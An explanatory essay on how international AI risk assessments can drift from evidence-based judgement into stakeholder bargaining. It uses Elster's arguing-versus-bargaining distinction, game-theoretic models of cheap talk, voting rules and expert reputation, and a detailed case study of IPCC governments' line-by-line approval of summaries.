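# When collective AI risk assessments turn into stakeholder bargaining

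## What separates assessing a risk from bargaining over it?

Governments, companies and researchers increasingly judge the risks of artificial intelligence together, in international reports, expert panels and codes of practice where dozens or hundreds of people must agree on one text. The stated purpose is assessment, a collective judgement of what the evidence shows about a risk and how uncertain it is. But many of the participants, or the bodies that sent them, are stakeholders who gain or lose by what the text says. This gives them reasons to bargain, or settle the text through concessions, vetoes and trades. Drift is the shift from assessment to bargaining, whether or not anyone intends it. It matters because a minister who mistakes a bargained sentence for a finding will misjudge the danger.

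Suppose a draft report contains the sentence "Current AI models substantially increase the number of people who can carry out a serious cyberattack." In the published version, "substantially increase" has become "may increase".

The authors could have softened the sentence to "may increase" because of new evidence. A reviewer might have sent them a trial in which novices with an AI model broke into test systems only slightly more often than novices with a search engine, and they might have found the method sound and realised that they had relied on weaker studies. Alternatively, a delegate from a country with a large AI industry might have called the sentence unacceptable. Nobody produced a study, but the authors offered the softer wording because it was late and the meeting could not end without the delegate's agreement.

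A reviewer may soften a claim about cyberattacks because of the evidence, while a delegate may soften it because of what the delegate wants. The published words are identical in both cases, so a reader who has only the final text cannot tell which happened.

### Arguing and bargaining

The social scientist Jon Elster worked out the distinction between arguing and bargaining by studying two assemblies that wrote constitutions, in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French version of a 1995 chapter, he writes that people who want to reach agreement can argue, by trying to persuade each other with reasons, or bargain, by exchanging threats and promises. Someone who argues claims that a statement is valid, and the listener has to decide whether it is true or right. A threat needs only to be credible, so the listener has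 to decide whether the speaker can and will carry it out. Elster traces arguing to "the power of the better argument" and bargaining to "resources that can be used to make threats (and promises) credible" (quoted in Damele, *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*).

At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, southern delegates defended slavery by threatening to leave the Union and pointing out that the states might not ratify a constitution hostile to it. They barely tried to show that slavery was morally acceptable. In a risk assessment, the bargaining resources are usually more ordinary, such as a veto, a budget or control of data. Patience can also be a resource. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) counts time and the ability to hold out among the things that make a threat credible.

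Some subjects can't be bargained over. Elster observes that even in wage talks, the two sides debate facts such as the firm's finances or the expected rate of inflation, which they can no more bargain over than tomorrow's weather. The number of people who can carry out a cyberattack is also a fact that no concession will change. But people can bargain over how a report describes that fact, and they probably will if everyone has to sign the report.

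Listening for threats is a poor way to detect bargaining, because bargainers use the language of argument. They present their interests as principles. In the 1920s, Yale adopted an ostensibly neutral policy of geographical diversity because it wanted fewer Jewish students. Bargainers also present threats as warnings. In Elster's terms, a threat concerns what the speaker will do, and a warning concerns what will happen whatever the speaker does. A union leader who says "I won't be able to stop my members from striking" has formally given a warning. At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that the small states would find a foreign ally if the large ones dissolved the confederation, then added that he was describing a natural consequence and didn't mean to intimidate anyone.

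The equivalent in an assessment meeting is "governments will not use a report that says this". Coming from a government delegate, this is at least partly a threat. Even if it is sincere and true, it is evidence about how governments will receive the report, not about how many people can carry out a cyberattack.

### A working test

The validity of a claim does not depend on who makes it, whereas the credibility of a threat depends almost entirely on who makes it. One way to tell whether argument or bargaining changed a text is therefore to ask whether it would have changed if the same evidence had come from a party with no power to block the text. If it would have, the change came from argument, and if not, it came from bargaining.

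The authors changed the sentence for the reviewer with the trial, even though that reviewer had no power to block anything. The delegate offered only the word "unacceptable", which the authors would have ignored if a graduate student had sent it during public review.

A harder case is the delegate who holds a veto and also brings the trial. The test is whether the authors would have made the same change if the student had brought that trial. If so, the veto made no difference, however much the delegate's government wanted the softer wording. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on motives, which are nearly impossible to establish. In *Explicating Social Action*, Eriksen (2009) objects to Elster that observers cannot get firm knowledge of what really drives political actors, so they should not presume that self-interest does. The test requires no such presumption, and it allows that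 a company with billions at stake can be right about a study.

The test also applies when nobody voices an objection. Authors who weaken a draft because they expect a veto have let power change the text.

The test has two limits. It depends on what would have happened at a hypothetical meeting, which an outsider can only estimate from any surviving drafts and comments. It also identifies why a text changed, but not whether the change improved it. For example, authors sometimes overlook a good study until a powerful government points it out. Under the test, the resulting correction counts as bargaining even though it improves the text.

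### Four bodies and methods

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the oldest large model for international assessment of this kind. Governments founded it in 1988 as a body of governments, a choice Skodvin calls both novel and risky in *Origin and Design*. Scientists write its long reports. Delegates of the member governments meet with those scientists in plenary and approve each short summary for policymakers line by line.

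The Delphi method is a survey technique in which an organiser picks a group of experts and asks them the same questions in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the organiser shows them the group's answers and reasons so that they can revise their own.

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for it. FoxxeLabs' summary of the current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists contributions from more than 100 experts, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

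The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity under co-chairs Maria Ressa, a journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist. Four members have their main job at large American technology companies, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, 2026).

### Two things called consensus

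People use the word "consensus" for two different things in these exercises. In a panel, it can mean that experts assessed the evidence separately and their answers were found to match closely. In a negotiation, it means that nobody sustains an objection to a text. The IPCC produces both. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) distinguishes the line-by-line agreement between governments and scientists on a summary from the consensus that emerges within a team of chapter authors. It also reports the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's distinction between what a group collectively believes and what its members believe. A group can adopt a claim that no member would have written alone.

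Negotiators deliberately choose wording that each side can read in its own way. This is a good way to get a constitution written but a bad way to report a probability. When Italy wrote its constitution after the Second World War, the Christian Democrats wanted it to declare marriage indissoluble and the Communists did not. Damele recounts that Aldo Moro and Palmiro Togliatti settled for a while on calling the family a "natural society", which each party could interpret differently.

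Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI-caused disaster at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. A panel can publish all five numbers, or the median of 10. In a negotiation, the experts have to find words that all five will sign, such as "the risk cannot be excluded". They all believe that sentence, but readers can't tell from it whether the risk is 2 percent or 40. If one party will veto anything stronger, whatever the evidence, the sentence would stay the same even if new research doubled every estimate.

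A statement is evidence of danger only to the extent that people would have been less likely to make it if the danger were smaller. Suppose five assessors work independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of calling a risk serious if it is serious and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. If all five call it serious, the evidence favours "serious" by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four of them instead copied the first, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If five delegates would have signed "AI may pose serious risks" in either case, the ratio is 1 to 1, so their agreement is no evidence about the risk.

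Actual settlements lie somewhere between assessment and bargaining, because delegates do respond to evidence. A government that accepts a sentence plainly against its interest has probably run out of ways to dispute it.

Scientists also bargain among themselves when no diplomats are involved. Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that researchers may agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common opponent. De Pryck and Hulme list Miller's conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge: the parties use common standards of evidence, different lines of evidence seem to converge, and the parties come from diverse social backgrounds. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (online 2012), Beatty studied a group of scientists who had to set a maximum acceptable dose of radiation, and found that concern for their credibility and authority shaped how they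 negotiated. Such committees often "jointly accept" a position in public without revealing how much their members disagree.

The climate scientist James Hansen argued that the sea-level projections in the IPCC's fourth assessment were too low because the need for consensus had led its writers to discount new and still uncertain work on ice sheets. If Hansen was right, the text recorded what the writers could all accept and left out a danger that some of them had reason to take seriously.

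### What drift is not

Drift occurs only when a bargained text is presented to readers as an assessment, so open negotiation over policy does not count. Interests legitimately matter in deciding how much to spend on defence against cyberattacks and who should pay, and nobody mistakes the resulting treaty for a measurement. The United Nations has set up a separate forum for such negotiation, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General described it as the place where governments begin to turn the panel's science into action (United Nations, 2026).

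Heavy revision doesn't show that an assessment has drifted into bargaining, because review exists to change drafts. Interested parties often make the best reviewers because they have the strongest reason to look for mistakes. The IPCC defends its line-by-line approval partly on the grounds that discussion makes statements clearer and more direct, and that the authors' presence ensures changes stay consistent with the underlying report. An approval session that works this way is assessment, even with 100 governments in the room.

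Drift also differs from fraud, which requires someone who knows that the text is false. Both "may increase" and "cannot be excluded" were true. A summary made up entirely of true sentences can still mislead readers about the danger if the sentences that would have corrected their impression were cut in the meeting. This makes drift harder to expose than fraud, and accusing the participants of dishonesty is usually unfair and irrelevant.

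### A question of degree and place

Hardly any real exercise is purely assessment or purely bargaining. Gambetta (1998) writes in *Claro!* that deliberation falls between pure argument and pure bargaining and typically contains both, and that the two are sometimes hard to separate because people also use arguments as cover for bargaining. Gambetta and Elster still reject the cynical conclusion that all argument is bargaining in disguise. A party that has to give public reasons cannot ask for everything it wants, because a reason that fits its interest too neatly arouses suspicion, an effect Elster calls the civilising force of hypocrisy.

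The mix of arguing and bargaining depends on the setting. Elster found that in private, speakers have less need to disguise their interests, so they bargain more. But they can also change their minds without losing face, so the arguing that remains is better. Madison's notes on the Philadelphia convention, which met in secret, record some exceptionally good reasoning and some exceptionally hard bargains. Neither appears in the records of the Paris assembly, which met before a noisy public.

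A single report can contain both assessment and bargaining, so the test applies to each change rather than to the whole report. The authors may have settled the chapter on cyberattacks by argument over months of review, while delegates traded away one adjective in its summary on the last night. Value judgements alone do not make a report a bargain, since even a careful assessment involves choosing which harms to examine.

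## Why do assessors and delegates start to bargain?

An assessment becomes worth influencing once somebody plans to use it. If ministers will carry a report into the next round of talks, or a regulator will copy its definitions into a rule, the way it describes a danger limits what a government can later refuse to do. Changing a sentence before publication is easier than arguing against it for years afterwards. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, build a theory on this point. In one of their examples, governments successfully insisted that United Nations climate reports not group countries by past emissions and wealth, very likely because they feared the groups would become a precedent for emission cuts or payments. In another, the World Bank's rankings of business conditions for 2018 and 2020 contained irregular data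 after pressure from several governments, including China's.

Bayer and Crippa expect governments to press hardest where the rules give them a part in drafting, where the information could constrain them, and where nobody can control its spread after release. They list AI among the technical subjects on which international bodies rely heavily on states for information, which makes it hard to limit states' involvement. They don't assume that governments act in bad faith; some obstruct, but others want a global report to describe their own region accurately.

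How the wish to influence a text turns into bargaining depends partly on the aggregation rule, which combines individual judgements into a group result, and partly on what readers will believe. Economists have modelled these factors separately, and each model leaves out something that matters in a real panel.

### What an interested speaker can convey

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing to send it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows the truth and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. They showed that if the two want different things, the speaker can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges widen as their interests diverge, until the listener learns nothing from the message.

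*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024), gives a version simple enough to calculate. A danger has a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely beforehand. A delegate knows the score and wants readers to act as if it were 10 points lower, and readers know this. If the delegate names an exact score, readers will add 10 points, so the delegate has a reason to take off 20, and no exact score is believable. The delegate can credibly send at most two messages, "below 70" and "above 70". Readers act on the middle of the range they hear, which is 35 for the first message and 85 for the second. A delegate who knows that the score is 70 wants them to act on 60, which is 25 points from either, and so gains nothing by lying. With a gap of 2 points instead of 10, up to five ranges are possible. With a gap of 25, there is only one, so the delegate might as well stay silent.

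So some vague wording can arise without negotiation, because a precise statement from that speaker would not have been credible. In this version of the model, both sides, including the delegate, do better on average when the messages are more precise.

Real assessments differ from the model in ways that mostly help the reader. They have several speakers, and Wolitzky shows that two informed speakers can both be truthful if the listener would respond to a contradiction by doing something neither of them wants. They also cover several risks. A delegate who wants as little alarm as possible can still credibly say which of two risks is worse if they don't care which one causes the alarm, though a delegate with an industry to protect usually does care. Readers can also check published studies, so the model applies best where the evidence is thin or private, such as a company's unpublished safety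 tests. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that the listener knows the speaker's interest and allows for it, because a minister reading a summary may not.

### Five experts and one number

In this example, each of the five experts discussed earlier, whose estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ranged from 2 to 40 percent, wants the panel's figure to be as close as possible to their own. The table shows the figure that each of three aggregation rules produces from their reports, and how it changes when one expert exaggerates or the panel's membership changes.

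| Reports | Mean | Median | Strongest "at least x percent" that all accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 15.4 | 10 | 2 |
| The last expert reports 90 instead of 40 | 25.4 | 10 | 2 |
| Two more members believe 40 | 22.4 | 20 | 2 |
| One more member believes 0 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 0 |

When the group takes the mean, the most worried expert can raise the result by 10 points by reporting 90, and the others can lower it by reporting less than they believe. If all five anticipate one another correctly, four end up reporting 0 and one reports 100, for a mean of 20. That is fairly close to the honest mean of 15.4, but the individual answers no longer show how much the experts disagree. In *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation for the average voting rule*, Renault and Trannoy calculate bounds on how far the average vote can stray from the average true preference in a large group.

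The median removes this temptation. The expert who believes 40 can move it only by reporting less than 10, which moves it further from 40. Likewise, the experts who believe 2 and 5 can move it only by reporting more than 10, which moves it further from what they believe. The expert who believes 10 already has the desired result.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin considered rules that ask each member for a single preferred value, treat all members alike, and never choose a result that everyone would be glad to change. He proved that the only such rules that never reward a false report are the median and its variants, in which the organiser adds some fixed ballots to the real ones before taking the median. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) calls the fixed ballots phantom voters.

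Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging shifts the temptation to exaggerate to the experts with the next most extreme views. If an expert who believes 20 reports 100, the panel discards the 100 instead of another expert's 40, and the trimmed mean rises from 11.7 to 18.3. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) found in theory and in experiments that people keep exaggerating unless the trimming is extreme, with the median as the limiting case.

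Moulin's theorem assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has one favourite result and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose the expert who believes 40 thinks a figure of 10 would be the worst outcome, because ministers would answer it with a token measure, whereas 5 would look absurd and discredit the panel. This expert should report 0, which pulls the median down to 5. Thresholds can have a similar effect. If a rule takes effect at 15 percent, a company may care a great deal whether the figure is 14 or 16, but not whether it is 16 or 40.

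The theorem also treats a member's estimate as the outcome that member wants. But a conscientious expert wants the panel to be right, and might well lower their estimate from 40 to 25 after hearing why four colleagues disagree.

Even when the condition holds, the median protects only against false reports by panel members. Adding two members who sincerely estimate 40 doubles the median from 10 to 20. Anyone who understands this will try to influence who is appointed rather than what members report.

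### When everyone has to agree

If any member can block a sentence of the form "the chance of catastrophe is at least x percent", the expert with the lowest estimate, 2 percent, will block anything higher. The strongest version that passes is therefore "at least 2 percent". The other four experts think this understates the danger, and the most worried of them thinks it does so by a factor of twenty.

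The unanimity rule also gives members no reason to exaggerate. It belongs to Moulin's family, since adding four phantom ballots at 0 to the five real ones makes the lowest real ballot the median, so a member gains nothing by reporting 90. But under unanimity the least worried member decides the figure. Appointing one new member who believes 0 brings it down to 0, and no number of worried newcomers can raise it.

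The five experts would also agree to "at most 40 percent", and readers would learn a lot from the two statements together. But a delegate who fears a headline with the number 40 in it has a reason to block the second statement, whether or not it is true.

Agreement is harder to reach with more members. If each delegation has an independent 5 percent chance of finding a sentence intolerable, five delegations will all accept it 77 percent of the time, but 100 delegations will do so less than 1 percent of the time. Actual meetings agree more often than this, because delegations share interests and objecting takes time and uses up goodwill. Much also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the sentence is dropped, a delegate who is content with silence loses nothing from a deadlock, so those who want a warning have to accept softer wording to get one.

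A subtler problem arises even when all members want the same thing. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who each hold some private, imperfect evidence and vote without talking to each other. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, and in that case their evidence probably outweighs the juror's own. The juror may therefore vote to convict despite holding evidence of innocence, so the rule can protect innocent defendants less than most people expect.

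Suppose five assessors must all sign before a report can call a risk serious, and each one's evidence is right 70 percent of the time. One of them has evidence that the risk is not serious. Withholding that signature changes the outcome only if the other four sign. If those four are following their evidence, the odds that the risk is serious are (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, even after counting the contrary evidence, so it is sensible to sign. But the other four can reason the same way, and then their signatures no longer reflect their evidence either.

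In one solution of the model, assessors with contrary evidence sign about 58 percent of the time. If the risk is initially as likely to be serious as harmless, and the assessors consider both kinds of error equally bad, a panel that requires unanimity calls a harmless risk serious 18 percent of the time and fails to flag a serious one 49 percent of the time. Under simple majority rule, all five assessors can do no better than follow their evidence, and both error rates are 16 percent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury grows.

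This result depends heavily on the jurors not talking before they vote. Assessors who shared a goal could tell each other what they knew, and the voting rule would hardly matter. Discussion helps less when members have private interests, because they may withhold evidence that they expect to move the group away from the outcome they want. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* compares majority and unanimity in a model where members have both a personal bias and imperfect evidence, and talk before they vote. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Unlike jurors, assessors can also reword the claim they are judging. A panel that disagrees about "serious" will often settle on "potentially serious", so the 18 and 49 percent figures are a poor guide to how often real reports go wrong.

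The standard jury models also assume that the members' evidence is independent. *When Consensus Acquits* drops that assumption and allows that someone may have captured the whole court. An honest court and a captured one are then hardest to tell apart when the vote is unanimous. Its example of a sensible response is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

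### Trading one paragraph for another

So far the panel has had one statement to settle. A summary has dozens, and each government cares about some more than others. Bayer and Crippa report that governments comment on the passages likely to have consequences at home. These uneven priorities make it possible to trade a concession on one statement for a concession on another.

Suppose the evidence supports strong wording in two paragraphs, one on cyberattacks and one on job losses. Country A has large AI companies and loses 10 points, on some scale of political harm, if the cyberattack paragraph stays strong. Country B has a large call-centre industry and loses 10 if the jobs paragraph stays strong. Each mildly prefers the other paragraph to be accurate, and loses 3 if it is weakened. If each country resists the other's request for weaker wording, both paragraphs stay strong and each country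 loses 10. If both stop resisting, both paragraphs are weakened and each country loses only 3.

This deal leaves readers, who weren't in the room, with two misleading paragraphs. Both parties come out ahead, so nobody present has a reason to complain. It would be a good deal in a treaty negotiation, where the parties themselves have to live with the result. In an assessment, each paragraph ends up worded the way the party with the most at stake in it wanted, and the strength of the evidence matters only if someone is willing to make a concession to defend it.

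Settling each paragraph by a median would not prevent such trades, because two members who shift their votes together can both gain. Jennings and colleagues extend the analysis to several questions at once, for members whose wishes on one question don't depend on the answer to another, but the median still protects only against a member acting alone.

To trade, each side must know what the other wants and trust it to deliver, which is risky when one paragraph comes up on Monday and the other on Friday. Delegates who will meet again next year have more reason to keep their word. Authors can refuse a wording that the underlying report doesn't support, but that won't stop a trade in which both wordings are defensible.

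### Wanting to look competent

An expert with no government or employer to please may still want a reputation for being well informed. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this desire usually doesn't encourage honesty, even when everyone eventually learns who was right. In the paper's model, an expert receives private evidence and makes a report, which an evaluator later compares with what happened. In the main examples, the expert is tempted to shade the report towards what people expected beforehand, because an extreme prediction looks like the product of poor evidence.

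In the simplest version, there are two possible outcomes and the expert can say only which one the evidence favours. An expert whose evidence is right 70 percent of the time will report it truthfully only if each outcome was between 30 and 70 percent likely to begin with. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, and the expert then finds alarming evidence that raises it to about 21 percent. A catastrophe is still unlikely, so the expert gives the reassuring report, which is more likely to look right later, and nobody else learns that the risk has doubled.

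*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) found that the effect builds up when experts speak in turn. Suppose the odds start even and each expert has the same 70 percent accuracy as before. If the first two speakers both call a risk serious, the probability that it is serious rises to about 84 percent. A third speaker with contrary evidence still thinks "serious" is more likely to be right, and agrees. Everyone who follows does the same, so a panel of twenty conveys no more information than its first two members.

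Changing the order of speakers has limited benefits. Letting junior members speak first, as the Sanhedrin did, is best only in special circumstances, because a few juniors who agree can silence a senior. With five or more experts of nearly equal standing, no speaking order reveals everything they know. Appointing more capable experts can make matters worse, because the others are afraid to contradict them. Sometimes it is better to have everyone answer at the same time.

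Reputation can also push experts apart. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) considered a contest in which only the best forecaster wins a prize. They found that forecasts spread out too much, because a forecaster gains little from being right when everyone else is right too. An expert who hopes to be remembered for predicting a harm that others missed has a similar reason to say 90 when the evidence suggests 40. Predicting which way experts will distort their estimates therefore requires knowing what advances their careers.

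All of these reputational models assume that the truth comes out in time to judge the expert, but for a catastrophe that may never happen, it often won't. Twenty years without a catastrophe are consistent with an estimate of 2 percent and with one of 20 percent. Evaluators who can't compare a report with the outcome can compare it only with what people already believed, which gives experts even more reason to report the expected answer. Experts may misreport even when there is an outcome to check against. The laboratory experiment *Looking into Crystal Balls* found pervasive misreporting even under conditions where the theory allows truthful reporting.

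## What do governments change when they approve an IPCC summary line by line?

The IPCC is a good place to compare these models with practice. It publishes its draft reports, governments' comments and the authors' replies, and a separate news service, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports on the approval sessions. Researchers have used this material to count the changes between draft and approved summaries and to work out who wanted them. The counts show fairly well where governments push for changes. They are much weaker evidence on whether those changes make a summary less accurate, because a government that asks for a change may be right.

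### From draft to approved text

Three working groups write the IPCC's main reports, on the physical science of climate change, on its impacts, and on mitigation (ways to cut emissions). Under IPCC procedures (2018), the scientists who co-chair a working group are responsible for drafting its summary. Experts and governments comment on an early version while they review the underlying report. Governments then comment in writing on a final draft, the authors revise it, and government delegates go through the revised text line by line in plenary. *Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, reports that governments often receive the last version only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.

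In plenary, delegates raise objections, and the authors and co-chairs explain the evidence or offer new wording until nobody objects. Governments accept the underlying report as a whole rather than line by line, and its cover must carry a statement that they have not approved it in detail.

The authors' power comes mainly from the rule that a summary must agree with the underlying report. The procedures call for consulting the chapters' lead authors on whether it does. The rule gives them little help against omissions, because a summary can leave out a finding and still be consistent with the report. An author who wants to keep the finding has to persuade every delegation that it belongs in a short text for ministers.

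Authors may also change the underlying report after governments have accepted it, where this is necessary to match the approved summary, and they must list these changes in writing. Both corrections and concessions made in plenary can reach the chapters this way.

The principles of the IPCC require "best endeavours" to reach consensus and, if that fails, an explanation of the differing views. The rules therefore allow a sentence to stay in the summary even if one delegation rejects it, though delegates at the 2014 session on mitigation did not use this option.

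### Eight summaries, before and after

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft that governments received with the approved text for all eight summaries in the IPCC's fourth (2007) and fifth (2013 and 2014) assessments. In every case the approved text was longer than the draft, by 17 to 53 percent.

Mach and colleagues counted every revision to the 2014 IPCC summary on impacts and found 886. The IPCC authors made 598 before the plenary, after reading the written comments, and the other 288 came during it. The researchers classified each revision under up to two purposes. The table shows the main purposes, leaving out typographical fixes and two very small categories.

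| Purpose of the revision | Share before the plenary | Share in the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Comprehensiveness, such as more examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

A change like the one from "substantially increase" to "may increase" in the cyberattack example would presumably fall in the last category, which is small at both stages. Additions were much more typical of the plenary, and they often gave an example or an implication that policymakers cared about. The plenary produced a third of the revisions but 46 percent of the extra length.

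The people who sorted these revisions had helped to run the process. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Christopher Field, one of the study's four authors, co-chaired the working group that wrote the summary, and he called the approval process "a little jewel". Katharine Mach, who did the coding, and Michael Mastrandrea had both helped to edit the report. Their familiarity is useful because an outsider comparing two drafts often can't tell why a phrase changed. But none of the eleven categories was for a concession to a delegation. If the summary's authors had played down a finding to win a government's agreement, Mach would probably have coded it as a change of emphasis.

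Mach and colleagues also compared word counts, which don't depend on anyone's labels. For each summary, they divided the number of words deleted by the number added. In six of the eight summaries the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17, or at most about one word deleted for every six added. It reached 0.33 in the 2014 summary on mitigation and 0.47 in the 2007 summary on impacts, and published accounts describe the sessions that approved those two as especially tense. Mach and colleagues aren't sure whether conflict caused the cuts or whether the authors had rewritten so much beforehand that delegates struggled to review the new text and became frustrated.

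Politically sensitive passages usually got longer. In the 2013 summary on physical science, the findings on an apparent pause in warming, which the press had seized on before the session, went from 54 words to 128. The carbon budget was harder to get approved at the same session. It rests on the finding that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, and China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. According to *Changing climate change*, delegates reportedly approved this part last. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapter had expected opposition because of review comments and rumours, and had made sure that each of its sentences had backing. The finding stayed in the summary, and the text on cumulative emissions nearly doubled, from 145 words to 275.

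The words added during approval don't always add information. In a Rainforest Journalism Fund article, Field says some statements ended up "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements", though he insists that the summary remained entirely consistent with the science.

Whether a passage survives can also depend on the session. In 2014, drafts of two summaries had a box on the article of the UN climate convention that sets the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. In the summary on impacts, the box survived long discussions in March and grew from 445 words to 593. In the summary of the synthesis report, which draws on all three working groups, a 156-word box on the same article was dropped that autumn because the delegates failed to agree. The two texts were different, but the evidence on dangerous warming can hardly have changed much in seven months,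 so the negotiation probably decided the outcome. Mach and colleagues stress how much depends on how the chairs manage a session.

### The 2014 summary on mitigation

The IPCC's leaders long denied that politics altered the summaries. *Governmental Approval* quotes Sir John Houghton, a member of the IPCC's Bureau, who wrote in 2007 that nobody had made any change "for political or ideological reasons". This position became hard to defend after governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary on mitigation.

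The draft of this summary sorted countries into the four groups mentioned earlier, from high income to low income, which governments insisted on removing. The Center for American Progress compared a leaked draft with the approved summary and found that the classification was gone, although the underlying report kept the information. Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten figure panels that were removed, which had shown emissions by income group or by region.

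Grouping countries by income showed where emissions were growing. David Victor, a lead author of the report, told KPBS (2014) that most of the growth was coming from upper-middle-income countries, and that this was among the most important facts for anyone serious about policy. Governments were due to negotiate a global agreement in Paris the following year. Diego Pacheco, the head of Bolivia's delegation, objected to how others might use the figures. He said developing countries worried that the graphs would help industrialised countries, which they held historically responsible, to reopen the question of who should bear the burden. Carbon Brief reports that the delegates could not agree and had little time left, so they removed the material entirely.

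The section on international cooperation shrank too, from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, an economist who had jointly led the chapter behind it, wrote to the working group's three co-chairs to complain. He published the letter two weeks later, with Resources' *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*. National Geographic (2014) quotes his complaint that the session had removed any text that was "uncomfortable for any one individual government". He estimated that this was almost 75 percent of the section, while Mach and colleagues measured 66 percent. The delegation least willing to accept a sentence decided whether it stayed, much as the least worried expert decides the outcome under a unanimity rule.

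Stavins accepted the shortened section. He told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that refusing "would have brought down the house of cards", because the governments would not have approved the document. So the risk of losing the whole summary put pressure on an author as well as on delegates.

In his letter, Stavins put much of the blame on the procedure. He wrote that the IPCC should not put government representatives in the "fundamentally untenable position" of having to approve a text on international cooperation unanimously (quoted in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2014). The co-chairs replied that he had raised relevant and important questions (*Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)*, IPCC, 2014). When some commentators used his letter to attack climate science, Stavins answered that he had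 criticised what happened to one section of one summary (*Understanding the IPCC*, Resources).

Victor went further, saying that policymakers had "over-stepped their bounds" and that in an ideal world there would be a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, disagreed. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he denied that the document had become a summary by policymakers and said it was firmly based on the science, though he would have liked wider agreement, especially on how well past climate policies had worked. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped write the report, published *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation* in 2014. According to Mach and colleagues, the three wanted scientists and governments to keep producing summaries together and opposed insulating the process from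 politics.

Edenhofer and his critics could both be right, since he was defending what remained in the summary and they were objecting to the deletions. Whether the deletions count as bargaining depends on whether anyone had a good scientific case for them. There was some case against grouping countries by income. Income is only one way to sort countries, and Carbon Brief notes that other factors, such as energy efficiency policies, also explain differences in emissions, so readers of a graph by income might infer a cause that it doesn't establish.

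That would justify a caveat or a different grouping of countries. But the summary also lost figures by region, and the authors kept the material in the underlying report, so they evidently still thought it was sound. If a graduate student had raised the same objection during review, it might have led to a footnote, but it is hard to believe it would have led to the removal of three figures.

### Who objects to what

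Berlin might have been an exception. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, looked for a pattern across the six sessions that approved the three working groups' summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments. Hai used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's accounts to match countries' interventions to 574 draft statements. A country that asked for a change counted as opposing the draft wording, and one that resisted the change counted as supporting it. A statistical model then placed 86 countries along a line according to the sides they had taken.

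The United States and other old industrial powers are at one end, and large emerging economies such as India are at the other. This differs from the division one might expect, between large polluters asking for weaker statements and vulnerable countries. Hai tested two explanations for a country's position: how it votes in the UN General Assembly, which reflects its attitude to the US-led international order, and how much greenhouse gas it emits. Voting explains 48 percent of the variation that emissions leave unexplained, and emissions explain 13 percent of what voting leaves unexplained.

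The main dispute in these plenaries seems to be about who caused climate change and who should pay for it. Disputes about how serious it is are less common, which may be why the findings on temperature grew in plenary while the income groups were removed. But the method may understate the conflict between polluters and vulnerable countries. Small countries sit in the middle of the line, and Hai thinks the more likely reason is that their delegations lack the capacity to intervene, rather than that their views are moderate. Deals made outside the plenary would also leave little trace in the records.

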